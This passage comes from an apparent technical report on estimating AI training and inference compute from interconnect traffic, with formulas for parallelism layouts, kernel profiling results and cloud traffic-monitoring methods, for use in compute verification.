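### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across t accelerators. Each accelerator computes a partial result, and an operation called an all-reduce then adds these results together and gives every accelerator the total. Each layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In the common ring method, where each accelerator passes pieces of the data to its neighbour, an accelerator sends 2(t − 1)/t times the size of its partial result per all-reduce.

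For one token, one layer and one accelerator in training:

1. The arithmetic is 72h²/t FLOPs.
2. The traffic is 4 all-reduces × 2(t − 1)/t × h numbers × 2 bytes, or 16h(t − 1)/t bytes.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives 4.5h/(t − 1) FLOPs per byte sent.

With h = 8,192 and t = 8, training performs about 5,300 operations per byte. Adding tokens or layers increases arithmetic and traffic in the same proportion, so batch size and model depth don't affect the ratio. Inference requires a third of the arithmetic and half the traffic of training, which gives 3h/(t − 1), or about 3,500 operations per byte.

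Narayanan and colleagues published a volume of 8bsh(t − 1)/t numbers per layer, where bs is the number of tokens, which agrees with line 2. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, get half as much because their simplified model merges a layer's attention and feed-forward blocks, so it needs only one all-reduce in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. A real model built that way would perform twice as many operations per byte.

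Recomputation runs the forward pass a second time, repeating its communication as well as its arithmetic. The formula in *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (2024) and the cost model in *RPEG* (2026) therefore both include six all-reduces per layer. The arithmetic rises to 96h² per token, and the ratio of hardware FLOPs to bytes becomes 4h/(t − 1). A verifier who wrongly assumes no recomputation would overstate hardware FLOPs by 12.5% and model FLOPs by 50%. Only the error in hardware FLOPs is within the European Commission's 30% margin.

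The method of adding up the results can matter more. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that each accelerator sends about half as much if the switches do the additions. The ratio then nearly doubles. In the simplest method, every accelerator sends its whole list to every other, which takes four times as much traffic as the ring when there are eight accelerators.

Tensor parallelism normally stays inside a server because of this low ratio. To stay busy in BF16, an H100 needs to perform about 2,200 FLOPs per byte sent over NVLink and 19,800 per byte sent over the network. These thresholds are double the earlier ridge points, which counted traffic in both directions. A ratio of 5,300 is high enough for NVLink but not for the network.

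### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator a group of n consecutive whole layers, called a stage. In training, a stage in the middle of the pipeline sends h numbers per token to the next stage and later sends h gradients (numbers that indicate how to change the model) back to the previous one, for a total of 4h bytes per token. The stage performs 72h²n FLOPs per token, or 18hn FLOPs per byte sent. With h = 8,192 and ten layers per stage, that is about 1.5 million FLOPs per byte. The first and last stages each send half as many bytes per token.

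*Demystifying the Communication Characteristics* gives 2bsh numbers per boundary between stages, counting both directions, or bsh each way. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) also gives bsh for each one-way transfer. For four sequences of 2,048 tokens with h = 8,192, one transfer is 134 MB at two bytes per number.

Two software choices can change the ratio by a large factor. Some schedules give each accelerator v separate groups of layers to reduce idle time, so every token visits it v times and the ratio falls by a factor of v. The other choice is how to send a stage's output when the operator combines pipelines with tensor parallelism. All t accelerators in the stage hold the same output, and simple software sends it t times. Narayanan and colleagues had each accelerator send only a fraction of the output, which cuts this traffic by a factor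 of t. With t = 8, a verifier who knows the model and the layout but not this setting could be wrong by a factor of eight.

### Data parallelism

In data parallelism, several replicas of the model train on different text. At the end of each step, they all-reduce their gradients, one for each of the P parameters, to stay identical. A replica that processes T tokens per step performs 6PT FLOPs and, if there are many replicas, sends about 4P bytes. It therefore performs about 1.5T FLOPs per byte sent. For d replicas, the exact figure is 1.5T × d/(d − 1).

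The model's size cancels out of the ratio of FLOPs to bytes. In an example by Avesani and colleagues, eight accelerators train a model with 128 million parameters, and each processes 65,536 tokens per step, which gives about 112,000 FLOPs per byte. According to Scher and Thiergart, for much of the training of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, each replica of the model ran on 128 H100s and processed 131,072 tokens per step. That gives about 197,000 FLOPs per byte. Llama 3.1 is about 3,000 times larger than the other model, but the ratios differ by less than a factor of two. A verifier can infer from gradient traffic the model's size multiplied by the number of steps, but still needs the batch size to calculate FLOPs.

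As a check on the arithmetic for Llama, a replica's 3.2 × 10^17 FLOPs in a 6.2-second step correspond to about 400 TFLOP/s per H100, or 41% of peak, which is a normal rate for training. Scher and Thiergart count 812 GB sent per step, half of what a ring would require, because they assume a central server adds up the gradients. Their ratio of operations to bytes is therefore 3T instead of 1.5T.

To save memory, operators can also divide the parameters among the replicas and gather them when needed, a method called ZeRO-3. Avesani and colleagues put its traffic at about 1.5 times that of ordinary data parallelism, so the ratio falls to about T. Because the parameters are gathered on every pass through the model, T is the number of tokens in one pass if the software splits a step into several.

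### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models replace part of each layer with a large set of smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The arithmetic depends on the active parameters, which are those a token uses. When the experts sit on different accelerators, each layer needs two exchanges, one to send the token to its experts and one to bring back the results. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) counts 116 exchanges per forward pass for DeepSeek-V3, which has 58 such layers.

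*Communicate the Change* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) gives the traffic between servers for one forward pass in BF16 as 4hLm bytes per token, where h is the hidden dimension, L is the number of expert layers and m is the average number of other servers that a token must reach. For DeepSeek-V3 on four servers, with h = 7,168 and m = 3, the formula gives 4.76 MiB per token. The model has about 37 billion active parameters, so the ratio is about 15,000 FLOPs per byte. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, with 22 billion active parameters, the ratio on four servers is about 9,500. Training triples the arithmetic and doubles the traffic, so both ratios rise by half. None of these figures includes traffic inside a server.

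The number of servers a token reaches depends on the token's content and on where the operator has placed the experts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the training software sends each token to at most four servers. Liu and colleagues' figures for a 131,072-token prompt are 609 GiB with 32 accelerators and up to 812 GiB with 128, as the formula predicts when m rises from three to four. Some software sends a separate copy for each of the eight experts, even when several share a server, which can more than double the traffic. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that a new arrangement of experts had a larger effect, cutting the data each GPU sent over NVLink from 928 to 144 MiB, a factor of 6.4.

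Operators can also compress the data exchanged. Liu and colleagues retrained Qwen3-30B-A3B to send mostly the changes in a token's numbers since an earlier layer. This reduced traffic between servers by 58% and average benchmark performance by 3.8 percentage points. The amount of arithmetic changed little, so a verifier who used the original formula would estimate less than half of the operations performed.

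### Training that synchronizes rarely

The data-parallel ratio assumes that replicas exchange gradients at every step. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, has them do so far less often:

1. Each replica starts from the same weights and trains alone for H steps on its own data.
2. It subtracts its new weights from the starting weights.
3. The replicas average these differences and use the average to update the shared model.
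4. Each replica copies the updated model and starts again.

A replica now performs 6PTH FLOPs for each exchange of about 4P bytes, so the ratio is 1.5TH FLOPs per byte. With the Llama run's 131,072 tokens per step, the ratio would rise from 197,000 at H = 1 to 4.7 million at H = 24 and 98 million at H = 500.

The quality of the resulting model limits how large H can be. Scher and Thiergart cite early results in which a 150-million-parameter model matched ordinary training with H = 500, but a 1.1-billion-parameter model was slightly worse with H = 125 and worse still with H = 500. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work reached 10 billion parameters and reduced communication by a factor of up to 500.

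The strongest evidence at larger sizes comes from *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo team, 2026), which used a much shorter interval, H = 24, to train models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters on eight groups of chips. Their average scores on text benchmarks were 51.6, 62.8 and 68.0, against 52.3, 62.5 and 67.8 for ordinary data parallelism. On vision benchmarks, the DiLoCo models scored 0.8 to 2.1 points lower. In a longer run, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens came within 0.3 points of ordinary data parallelism on both text and vision. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2–5 gigabits per second, according to Google DeepMind (2026).

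Longer intervals seem to reduce model quality more. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports DiLoCo's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, after 10 billion tokens of training: 18.65 with H = 100, 22.67 with H = 500 and 28.17 with H = 1,000. Perplexity is the exponential of the training objective, or loss, so the loss rose by about 0.2 with each increase in H. Raising H to 1,000 made little difference with 160 million parameters but noticeably worsened results with 600 million and 1.5 billion. In the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, by contrast, the method compared better with ordinary training as models grew. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns intervals of up to 1,000 steps and the second an interval of 24. There is therefore good evidence for a multiplier of 24 at 9 billion parameters, but the evidence for a multiplier of 500 without loss of quality is limited to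 much smaller models.

An operator trying to hide training might accept a worse model, and can also reduce traffic in other ways. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts the synchronization interval during training and reduces communication by a further 27% in pretraining. *NoLoCo* (2025) eliminates the all-reduce. Compression could save more. Scher and Thiergart guess that a hundredfold reduction from compression and another hundredfold from infrequent synchronization would combine into a 10,000-fold reduction. They call this estimate rough, partly because the compression result comes from fine-tuning rather than training from scratch. For 128 H100s and the Llama model, they estimate that ordinary data-parallel training needs 131 GB/s in each direction and inference only 85 KB/s. With both reductions, training needs 13 MB/s, which lowers the ratio of training traffic to inference traffic from 1.5 million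 to about 150.

The required bandwidth can fall by a larger factor than the number of bytes sent. For a 5-billion-parameter model spread over eight data centres, with one-second steps, Decoupled DiLoCo calculates that ordinary training needs 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. The paper's method needs 3.3 gigabits per second, or 0.84 with 4-bit numbers. The drop from 198 to 3.3 is a factor of 60, although H is only 24, because the chips can continue training while data is in transit. A monitor that records total bytes would show only the factor of 24.

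These savings apply only to traffic between replicas. If a replica spans many accelerators, those accelerators still exchange data at every step, and a monitor on each package would record it. DiLoCo can keep traffic low on every package's links only if each replica fits inside one package. Avesani and colleagues put the memory needed for training at four to ten times the size of the model's weights. By that estimate, Rubin's 288 GB could hold a replica of roughly 14 to 36 billion parameters.

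### The ratios together

The table uses the assumptions above. P is the number of parameters, A the number of active parameters, h the hidden size, t the number of accelerators that share a layer, n the number of layers per stage, T the number of tokens per replica per step, and H the number of steps between synchronizations. L is the number of expert layers, and m is the number of other servers reached. For models on one accelerator, the bytes are token data in either direction.

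| Layout | FLOPs per byte sent | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, one accelerator | P/2 | P = 70 billion | 3.5 × 10^10 |
| Training, one accelerator | 1.5P | P = 3 billion | 4.5 × 10^9 |
| Inference, tensor parallel | 3h/(t − 1) | h = 8,192, t = 8 | 3,500 |
| Training, tensor parallel | 4.5h/(t − 1) | h = 8,192, t = 8 | 5,300 |
| Inference, experts on several servers | A/(2hLm) | DeepSeek-V3, m = 3 | 15,000 |
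| Training, experts on several servers | 3A/(4hLm) | DeepSeek-V3, m = 3 | 22,000 |
| Training, data parallel with ZeRO-3 | T | T = 131,072 | 1.3 × 10^5 |
| Training, data parallel | 1.5T | T = 131,072 | 2.0 × 10^5 |
| Training, pipeline parallel | 18hn | h = 8,192, n = 10 | 1.5 × 10^6 |
| Training, DiLoCo | 1.5TH | T = 131,072, H = 24 | 4.7 × 10^6 |
| Training, DiLoCo | 1.5TH | T = 131,072, H = 500 | 9.8 × 10^7 |

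Large training runs combine several layouts, each of which adds traffic. Narayanan and colleagues trained a model with 145.6 billion parameters on 1,536 A100s, the generation before the H100. They used tensor parallelism across the eight accelerators in each server, eight pipeline stages and 24 replicas. With recomputation, each accelerator performed about 3.6 × 10^15 FLOPs per step. By the formulas above, it sent about 507 GB over NVLink for tensor parallelism. Over the network, it sent about 9 GB of gradients and, if it held two groups of layers, 2.4 GB of pipeline traffic. It therefore performed about 7,000 FLOPs per byte sent over NVLink and 320,000 per byte sent over the network. A verifier has to know which link the monitor is on and which traffic uses it.

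### How large the error can be

Tensor-parallel traffic is the best proxy for FLOPs. Its ratio of FLOPs to bytes depends on the hidden size, which is fixed for a given model, and on the number of accelerators that share a layer, which is usually small. A verifier who also knows the numeric format, the all-reduce method and whether the software recomputes could plausibly meet the 30% margin for short sequences. Pipeline traffic is nearly as good if the verifier knows the schedule. For data parallelism, the verifier needs T and H, which the operator can change without changing the model or the wiring. In mixture-of-experts models, the ratio also varies with the routing of tokens.

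The error grows quickly as the verifier knows less. Suppose the verifier knows that the chips are training with tensor parallelism, but not the hidden size (4,096 to 16,384, say) or the number of accelerators per layer (two to eight). The ratio then lies between 2,600 and 74,000, a factor of 28. For data-parallel training with 10,000 to a million tokens per replica per step and H from 1 to 500, the factor is 50,000. If the verifier knows nothing about the layout, the possible ratios span at least the range in the table, a factor of ten million.

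Two ordinary workloads can produce the same byte count. Suppose each of the eight H100s in a server sends 1 TB to the others in an hour.

In one case, the server runs a chatbot. The model has 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, and tensor parallelism splits it across all eight chips. Each chip sends 4.6 MB per token, so 1 TB in an hour corresponds to about 218,000 tokens, or 60 per second. In that hour, each chip performs 3.5 × 10^15 FLOPs, about 0.1% of what it could do at its BF16 peak.

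In the other case, each chip holds a replica of a 3-billion-parameter model and trains it on 786,432 tokens per step, for a total batch of 6.3 million tokens. Each step takes about 38 seconds, after which each chip sends 10.5 GB of gradients. In an hour, the chips complete 95 steps and again send 1 TB each. But each chip performs 1.35 × 10^18 FLOPs in that hour, which is 38% of its peak and about 380 times as many as in the chatbot case.

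In the second case, the estimate could be far off even if the model and layout were known. If each chip had processed 32,768 tokens per step and exchanged gradients after every step, 1 TB of traffic would correspond to 5.6 × 10^16 FLOPs. With the same number of tokens per step but DiLoCo's interval of 24 steps between exchanges, the total would again be 1.35 × 10^18.

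## Laboratory measurement: kernels with operations and bytes counted together

Calculated ratios of FLOPs to bytes depend on assumptions about how the software moves data. An engineer with full access to a chip can measure the ratio instead, because the chip's counters record both arithmetic and memory traffic. Such measurements show that arithmetic intensity depends on the implementation as well as the mathematics, and two programs computing the same result can differ tenfold in FLOPs per byte. However, nearly all of these measurements cover HBM and cache traffic, which a monitor outside the package cannot detect.

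### How the measurement works

Software for a GPU runs as a series of kernels, which are small programs that each do one job, such as a matrix multiplication. A profiler runs a kernel and reads the counters. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Roofline Performance Analysis for Deep Learning Applications*, set out a procedure for NVIDIA chips:

1. Divide the clock cycles that elapsed by the clock rate to get the running time.
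2. Count the additions, multiplications and combined multiply-adds on the ordinary arithmetic units, with two FLOPs for each multiply-add.
3. Multiply the number of matrix-unit instructions by the FLOPs in each, which is 512 on the V100, the chip they used.
4. Read the bytes moved at the L1 cache (inside each multiprocessor), the L2 cache and HBM.
5. Divide the FLOPs by each byte count, and plot the three intensities against the rooflines for the three levels.

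If the three intensities are close together, the data streams through the caches with little reuse. If the intensity is much higher at HBM than at L2, the L2 cache is supplying most of the data.

Yang and colleagues applied this to TensorFlow and PyTorch versions of a neural network that finds extreme weather in climate images, matching the settings of the two frameworks as closely as they could. The versions took about the same time to run, but their kernels differed considerably. In the forward pass, one TensorFlow kernel used the matrix units heavily, took 33% of the time and got most of its data from the L2 cache. PyTorch had no dominant kernel, and its most time-consuming one ran on the ordinary arithmetic units. Of TensorFlow's 5,129 kernel launches, 2,137 did no floating-point arithmetic, while PyTorch had 1,046 such launches. Most of these kernels converted numbers between formats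 or rearranged data.

Yang and colleagues found that TensorFlow's automatic tuning could also choose different algorithms from one run to the next. They collected one measurement per run to limit the profiler's overhead, so they had to switch on a special mode to make the runs comparable.

### Prompt processing and decoding

A language model first processes all the tokens of the prompt together, in a phase called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decoding. For each new token, the chip reads the model's weights and the KV cache from HBM. The KV cache holds the keys and values that attention computed for earlier tokens.

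At two FLOPs per two-byte BF16 weight, decoding for a single user should perform about 1 FLOP per byte of weights. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) profiled models of about 4 billion parameters on an H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, and counted about 8 FLOPs per byte. The matrix units work on tiles eight columns wide, so with one user, seven of the eight columns are padding and the hardware FLOPs are eight times the model FLOPs.

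Serving several users at once raises the intensity, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that on an H100 the weight calculations reach the ridge point at about 295 users. Serving more users doesn't raise the intensity of calculations on the KV cache, because each user's conversation has its own cache.

Two studies by overlapping teams confirm this on an H100 with slower memory than the standard model. *Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) profiled attention during decoding in four models, each with one user and with as many as fitted in memory. Dividing the measured FLOP/s by the measured bytes per second gives 0.59 to 0.64 FLOPs per byte in all eight cases. For the smallest model, going from one user to 512 increased both rates about sixfold and left the ratio almost unchanged.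 *SLIM* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2026) found 3.79 to 3.97 FLOPs per byte for a newer model, Mistral-7B, while the number of tokens in memory grew from 2,048 to 132,096.

Most of the difference between the two studies comes from the design of the models. In Mistral-7B, four attention heads share each stored key and value, so the chip does four times as much arithmetic with each byte it reads. Someone who knows the model and can count HBM bytes can therefore estimate the operations in decoding attention unusually well, since the intensity in the second study varied by only about 5%. An estimate made without knowing the model could be wrong by a factor of more than six.

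Prefill performs far more FLOPs per byte than decoding. When Ma and colleagues profiled a 4,096-token prompt, the matrix multiplications and attention ran at the chip's arithmetic limit for its clock speed at the time, which was 1.5–1.6 GHz during the matrix multiplications. The H200's memory bandwidth is 4.8 TB/s, so those multiplications must have performed at least about 170 FLOPs per byte. With the same weights, prefill therefore performed at least 20 times as many hardware FLOPs per byte as single-user decoding, and roughly 170 times as many useful FLOPs per byte.

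### FlashAttention

FlashAttention is a method of computing attention that keeps intermediate results on the compute die. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, compared it with the standard method, which works in three stages:

1. Multiply the queries by the keys, and write the resulting table of scores to HBM.
2. Read the scores back, turn each row into weights that add up to one (an operation called softmax), and write the weights to HBM.
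3. Read the weights back, multiply them by the values, and write the output.

As in the earlier 10,000-token example, most of the traffic comes from writing and rereading the tables. In the language model GPT-2, with 1,024 tokens and 64 numbers per token in each head, each table is 16 times as large as an input.

FlashAttention avoids this by tiling. It loads a block of keys and values into the fast memory of a multiprocessor, brings in blocks of queries, and computes the scores for each pair of blocks there. The difficulty is that softmax divides each score's exponential by the sum over the whole row, and the chip never has the whole row at once. The program therefore keeps two numbers per row: the largest score so far, m, and the sum so far, ℓ, of the exponentials of the scores after subtracting m. When a new block arrives with its own m_b and ℓ_b, the new maximum m′ is the larger of m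 and m_b, and the sum becomes

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) × ℓ + e^(m_b − m′) × ℓ_b

The program rescales the partial output in the same way. After the last block, the output is mathematically the same as the standard method's, and the tables have never left the die.

The backward pass in training needs the tables again, and the standard method reads them from HBM. FlashAttention keeps only the output and the row statistics, so it recomputes the scores from the queries and keys. This takes more arithmetic but less HBM traffic.

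Dao and colleagues measured FlashAttention and standard attention on an A100, for a forward and backward pass at GPT-2's dimensions. FlashAttention performed 75.2 billion FLOPs, 13% more than the 66.6 billion for standard attention. Both totals are about a twelfth of what the stated batch and sequence lengths imply, so they are useful only for comparing the two methods. FlashAttention moved 4.4 GB to and from HBM against 40.3 GB, and took 7.3 milliseconds against 41.7. It therefore performed about ten times as many FLOPs per byte, and a verifier who saw its HBM traffic but assumed standard attention would underestimate its FLOPs by the same factor.

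The intensity of FlashAttention also depends on where the bytes are counted. For one head with 4,096 tokens and 128 numbers per token, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates 8.6 billion FLOPs and about 4 MB of HBM traffic, or roughly 2,000 FLOPs per byte. But each block of queries reads all the keys and values, mostly from the L2 cache. With blocks of 128 queries, a formula in *Sim-FA* (2026), a paper on simulating these kernels, gives about 69 MB of L2 traffic, or about 124 FLOPs per byte for the same arithmetic.

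Measurements on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin, show that this kind of kernel can need little HBM traffic. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) reports that in one profile the matrix units were active 75.3% of the time and HBM only 3.0%. *MEROS* (2026), which describes an approximate form of attention for image models, reports that the L2 cache served 90–98% of its kernel's reads.

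This reuse depends on having many queries to process at once. In decoding, each user has only one new token, so the chip uses each key it loads for one query per head, or a few if heads share keys. In the 2025 study by Recasens and colleagues, FlashAttention stayed between 0.5 and 1 FLOP per byte in decoding. In the 2026 study, the L2 cache served at most 7% of requests.

### Other programs with the same arithmetic and different traffic

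Ordinary matrix multiplication also has several implementations. Smith and van de Geijn tested some on a processor whose memory bandwidth they could reduce. At low bandwidth, the standard algorithm slowed badly. Another algorithm ran faster because it made better use of the largest cache, though it performed the same multiplications.

An operator's choice of version may depend on the chip. Nishizawa, Kawai and Ren (2026), in *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers*, wrote up to six versions of one step of a fluid simulation. Some kept intermediate results on the die, and others passed the matrix multiplications to a library and stored intermediate results in HBM. At one problem size, a library version was 5.0% faster than the best on-die version on NVIDIA's GB200 but 6.9% slower on the A100. An operator who wanted the fastest program would therefore change the program's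 traffic pattern when changing chips.

The same program can move different amounts of data on different chips. *Estimating GPU Roofline Arithmetic Intensity with Off-the-Shelf LLMs and Compiler Artifacts* (2026) reports that a particle-simulation kernel moved 149–152 MB to and from memory on an A100 and an H100, but 290 MB on an A10, a smaller NVIDIA chip. This is probably because the larger chips reused more data in their caches, although the study did not isolate the cause.

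### Checking calculations against the profiler

A verifier who knows the program could use a calculation in place of the profiler, if the calculation is accurate enough. In *Pagoda*, Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) tested the accuracy of a tool that calculates FLOPs and memory traffic from a description of a neural network. They wanted to study the Jetson, a small NVIDIA computer for use outside data centres, but it lacks some of the necessary counters, so they checked the tool on an RTX 3090 graphics card. The table gives their results for five networks, with errors relative to the profiler's readings.

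| Network | FLOPs per byte, profiled | FLOPs per byte, calculated | Error in FLOPs | Error in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | 25.3 | 25.3 | −9% | −9% |
| MobileNetv3 (images) | 6.6 | 3.9 | −37% | +6% |
| YOLO-v8n (object detection) | 17.0 | 16.8 | +4% | +5% |
| LSTM (next word) | 6.8 | 7.2 | −6% | −11% |
| BERT Large (question answering) | 59.6 | 56.3 | −13% | −8% |

For four of the networks, the calculated intensity is within 6% of the measured one, partly because errors in FLOPs and bytes cancel. Multiplying it by the measured bytes would give a FLOP estimate well within the European Commission's 30% margin. For MobileNet, the estimate would be about 40% too low. The tool counts only useful operations, but much of the chip's arithmetic is on padding because many of MobileNet's layers do not fill the matrix units' tiles. When Prashanthi and colleagues changed one such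 layer to fit the tiles, the error in that layer's FLOPs fell below 6%.

The LSTM's software read the same weights several times, so the tool's estimate also had to be corrected to include the repeated reads. Prashanthi and colleagues also assume that a network's FLOPs and bytes do not depend on the hardware. This is unsafe for bytes, because the particle simulation moved almost twice as much data on the A10.

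The most accurate calculations of HBM traffic model the cache in detail. *TokenJoule* (2026), a method of estimating the energy use of language models, tracked which data remained in the L2 cache from one kernel to the next and predicted HBM bytes with an average error of 5.3% over 99 runs on an A100. Leaving out the cache raised the error to 263%, and assuming an unlimited cache raised it to 43.5%. The verifier would therefore need to know the kernel order and cache size as well as the model.

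*TileSight* (2026) describes a model that predicted the share of reads served by the L2 cache in 4,680 matrix multiplications, usually to within about one percentage point. For one large multiplication on an H200, however, it predicted 82% and the profiler measured 43%. The multiprocessors had drifted out of step, so they were using different parts of the matrices at the same time, and these did not all fit in the cache. As a result, 57% of reads missed the cache instead of the predicted 18%, about three times as many for the same number of floating-point operations.

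### What the links would have carried

In the FlashAttention experiment, the inputs, tables and outputs were all in the A100's own memory. The traffic that fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB was inside the package, so a link monitor would have recorded almost nothing with either method.

In single-user decoding, a BF16 model with 4 billion parameters does 1 useful FLOP per byte at the HBM interface but, if only tokens cross the link, 2 billion per byte on the link. Measured HBM intensities are therefore useful to a verifier who has trustworthy counts from inside the package, but not for converting link traffic into FLOPs.

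Chips with main memory outside the accelerator offer a closer parallel to link monitoring. *Programming AMD XDNA NPUs with Open-source Compiler Tools* (2026) analyses attention on AMD's accelerators for personal computers, with separate rooflines for three boundaries. Keeping intermediate results in the accelerator instead of external memory reduced traffic at the outer boundary, but traffic further inside could still limit the program's speed. An operator who keeps more data in HBM similarly reduces traffic on a data-centre chip's links.

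Few comparable measurements exist for the links of large accelerators. In 2020, Yang and colleagues left multi-server work for future research, and the 2026 measurements by Ma and colleagues cover a single GPU, so they include no communication between GPUs. Profiling also covers short stretches of work. Ma and colleagues profiled one step of each model, and the 2025 study by Recasens and colleagues averaged the first five attention kernels of a decoding step. An hour of link traffic from a running service would mix prefill, decoding and idle time in proportions that these experiments do not measure.

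## Field observation: what traffic records reveal about running workloads

Cloud companies continuously record the network traffic of AI jobs, mostly to find faults. The records show how long each training step takes and which accelerators work together. Researchers have also built a classifier that uses a chip's sensor readings to distinguish training from other work about 98% of the time. But identifying the kind of workload does not show how many operations it performs. Two training jobs can send equally large bursts of gradients at equal intervals while one performs six times as many FLOPs as the other.

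### Reading the layout from bursts

Training traffic is regular because every step repeats the same exchanges. *MegaScale* (2024) describes training on more than 10,000 GPUs, where software used this regularity as a health check. The software treated a sharp fall or unusual fluctuation in network traffic as a warning, and it started its recovery procedure if the traffic stopped.

Alibaba Cloud goes further and infers how customers have divided their models among GPUs, since for privacy reasons it cannot look at the models themselves. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SkeletonHunter*, describe the method:

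1. Record the throughput of every network card once a second. Each GPU normally has its own card.
2. Convert each record into frequencies, so that cards with the same rhythm of bursts have similar profiles.
3. Group the cards with similar profiles. Cards that hold the same position in different replicas of the model burst alike, because the replicas do the same work on different text. The groups should be as equal in size as possible, and no group may contain two cards from one server.
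4. Take the size of a group as the number of replicas, and divide the total number of cards by it to get the number of GPUs per replica.
5. Compare when the bursts begin within a replica. The first pipeline stage bursts before the second, so the delays give the order of the stages.

For a job on 512 GPUs with eight replicas, the grouping should produce 64 groups of eight GPUs. Each replica then has 64 GPUs, which could be eight pipeline stages of eight GPUs each. The interval between bursts gives the length of a training step, typically about 30 seconds in Alibaba's cloud.

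The system monitors more than 40,000 GPUs and about 2,000 jobs at a time. Over six months and more than two million jobs on one cluster, 98.2% of the network failures it reported were real, and it found 99.3% of the failures that Liu and colleagues knew of. These figures measure how well it finds faults, which is a more forgiving test than recovering the layout, because Alibaba uses the layout to choose which pairs of cards should exchange test messages, and a mistake may only cause some unnecessary messages. The method can also fail when customers are debugging or divide their models in unfamiliar ways. Alibaba already knows which GPUs belong to which job, which an outside verifier might not.

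Traffic from different jobs is hard to separate without knowing which job each chip was working on. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used to develop language models, used byte counts from switches that each served many servers. Around one job's peak, the traffic between servers and switches in one part of the cluster swung between 254.5 and 626.9 GB/s within seconds, and some of it came from another job on six servers nearby. A monitor on each accelerator package would avoid this mixing if the verifier knew each chip's job.

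Workloads other than AI training can also produce regular bursts. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes a neuroscience job whose NVLink traffic followed a repeating pattern of about 17 minutes, with further bursts roughly once a minute. Most jobs on the cluster it studied ran on a single GPU, and parallel jobs took up only 26% of the allocated GPU time. The other 74% went to jobs that had no traffic between GPUs to draw inferences from.

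The detail in a traffic record also depends on how often the monitor samples. Alibaba's one-second readings show peaks of about 15 gigabits per second, although the true peaks are close to the cards' limits of 200 or 400 gigabits per second. At 400 gigabits per second, a card can send a second's worth of the recorded peak traffic in under 40 milliseconds. Averaging preserves the number of bytes but hides how many messages carried them. The *SAKURAONE* measurements came once a minute, too infrequently to show the separate phases of a training step.

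### From bursts to operations

Traffic is fairly easy to calculate from a model and its layout, as the earlier formulas show. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested similar formulas on language models with 1.5 to 145 billion parameters. The predicted traffic volumes matched the measured ones closely, and predictions of the time spent computing, communicating and waiting were about 95% accurate. For a mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion parameters, the error was 8–10%.

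Those error rates don't apply to a verifier's estimate of FLOPs. Li and colleagues knew the model and the layout, and had measured beforehand how fast the GPUs ran. A verifier has to infer the workload from the traffic, and several workloads can produce the same burst.

Their 39-billion-parameter model can serve as an example. In one of their layouts, each replica occupies 16 GPUs, with four pipeline stages and four GPUs sharing every layer. Each GPU holds about 2.44 billion parameters and, with two replicas, sends 4.9 GB of gradients at the end of a step. Suppose a verifier sees a 4.9 GB burst every 30 seconds. If the verifier knows that there are two replicas, that gradients take two bytes each and that the software uses a ring all-reduce, the burst gives the number of parameters per GPU. It does not give the number of tokens. With recomputation, training takes about 8 FLOPs per parameter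 per token, so

FLOPs per GPU per step = 8 × 2.44 × 10^9 × tokens per replica

The table shows three jobs that all fit the gradient record, on GPUs with the H100's BF16 peak.

| Tokens per replica per step | Gradients sent per GPU | FLOPs per GPU per step | Share of peak over 30 s | Sent to next pipeline stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98,304 | 4.9 GB | 1.9 × 10^15 | 6.5% | 1.6 GB |
| 589,824 | 4.9 GB | 1.15 × 10^16 | 39% | 9.7 GB |
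| 1.52 million | 4.9 GB | 2.97 × 10^16 | 100% | 24.9 GB |

The last column would help, because pipeline traffic grows with the number of tokens. A GPU sends 2h bytes per token to the next stage, where h is the hidden size, 8,192 here. A verifier who knows h can therefore calculate the number of tokens and then the FLOPs, but knowing only that h lies between 4,096 and 16,384 leaves a fourfold uncertainty. Software that avoids sending duplicate copies of a stage's output would increase that uncertainty by another factor of up to four in this layout.

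Tensor-parallel traffic could in principle reveal the hidden size. Sequences move through the pipeline in small groups called micro-batches, and with recomputation each layer performs six all-reduces per micro-batch. If a monitor could count these all-reduces, dividing the count per micro-batch by six would give the number of layers the GPU works on, which is 12 in this example. Four GPUs share each layer, so a layer has 2.44 billion × 4/12, or about 813 million, parameters. Setting that equal to the standard 12h² gives h ≈ 8,230, within 1% of the true value.

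A monitor that saw every message on every link might be able to estimate the FLOPs of an ordinary transformer without the operator's declaration. Li and colleagues ran their formulas only in the forward direction, so their experiments don't show how large the error would be when estimating FLOPs from traffic. The method would fail for a model with unusual layers, and an operator could defeat it by sending padding or compressed data.

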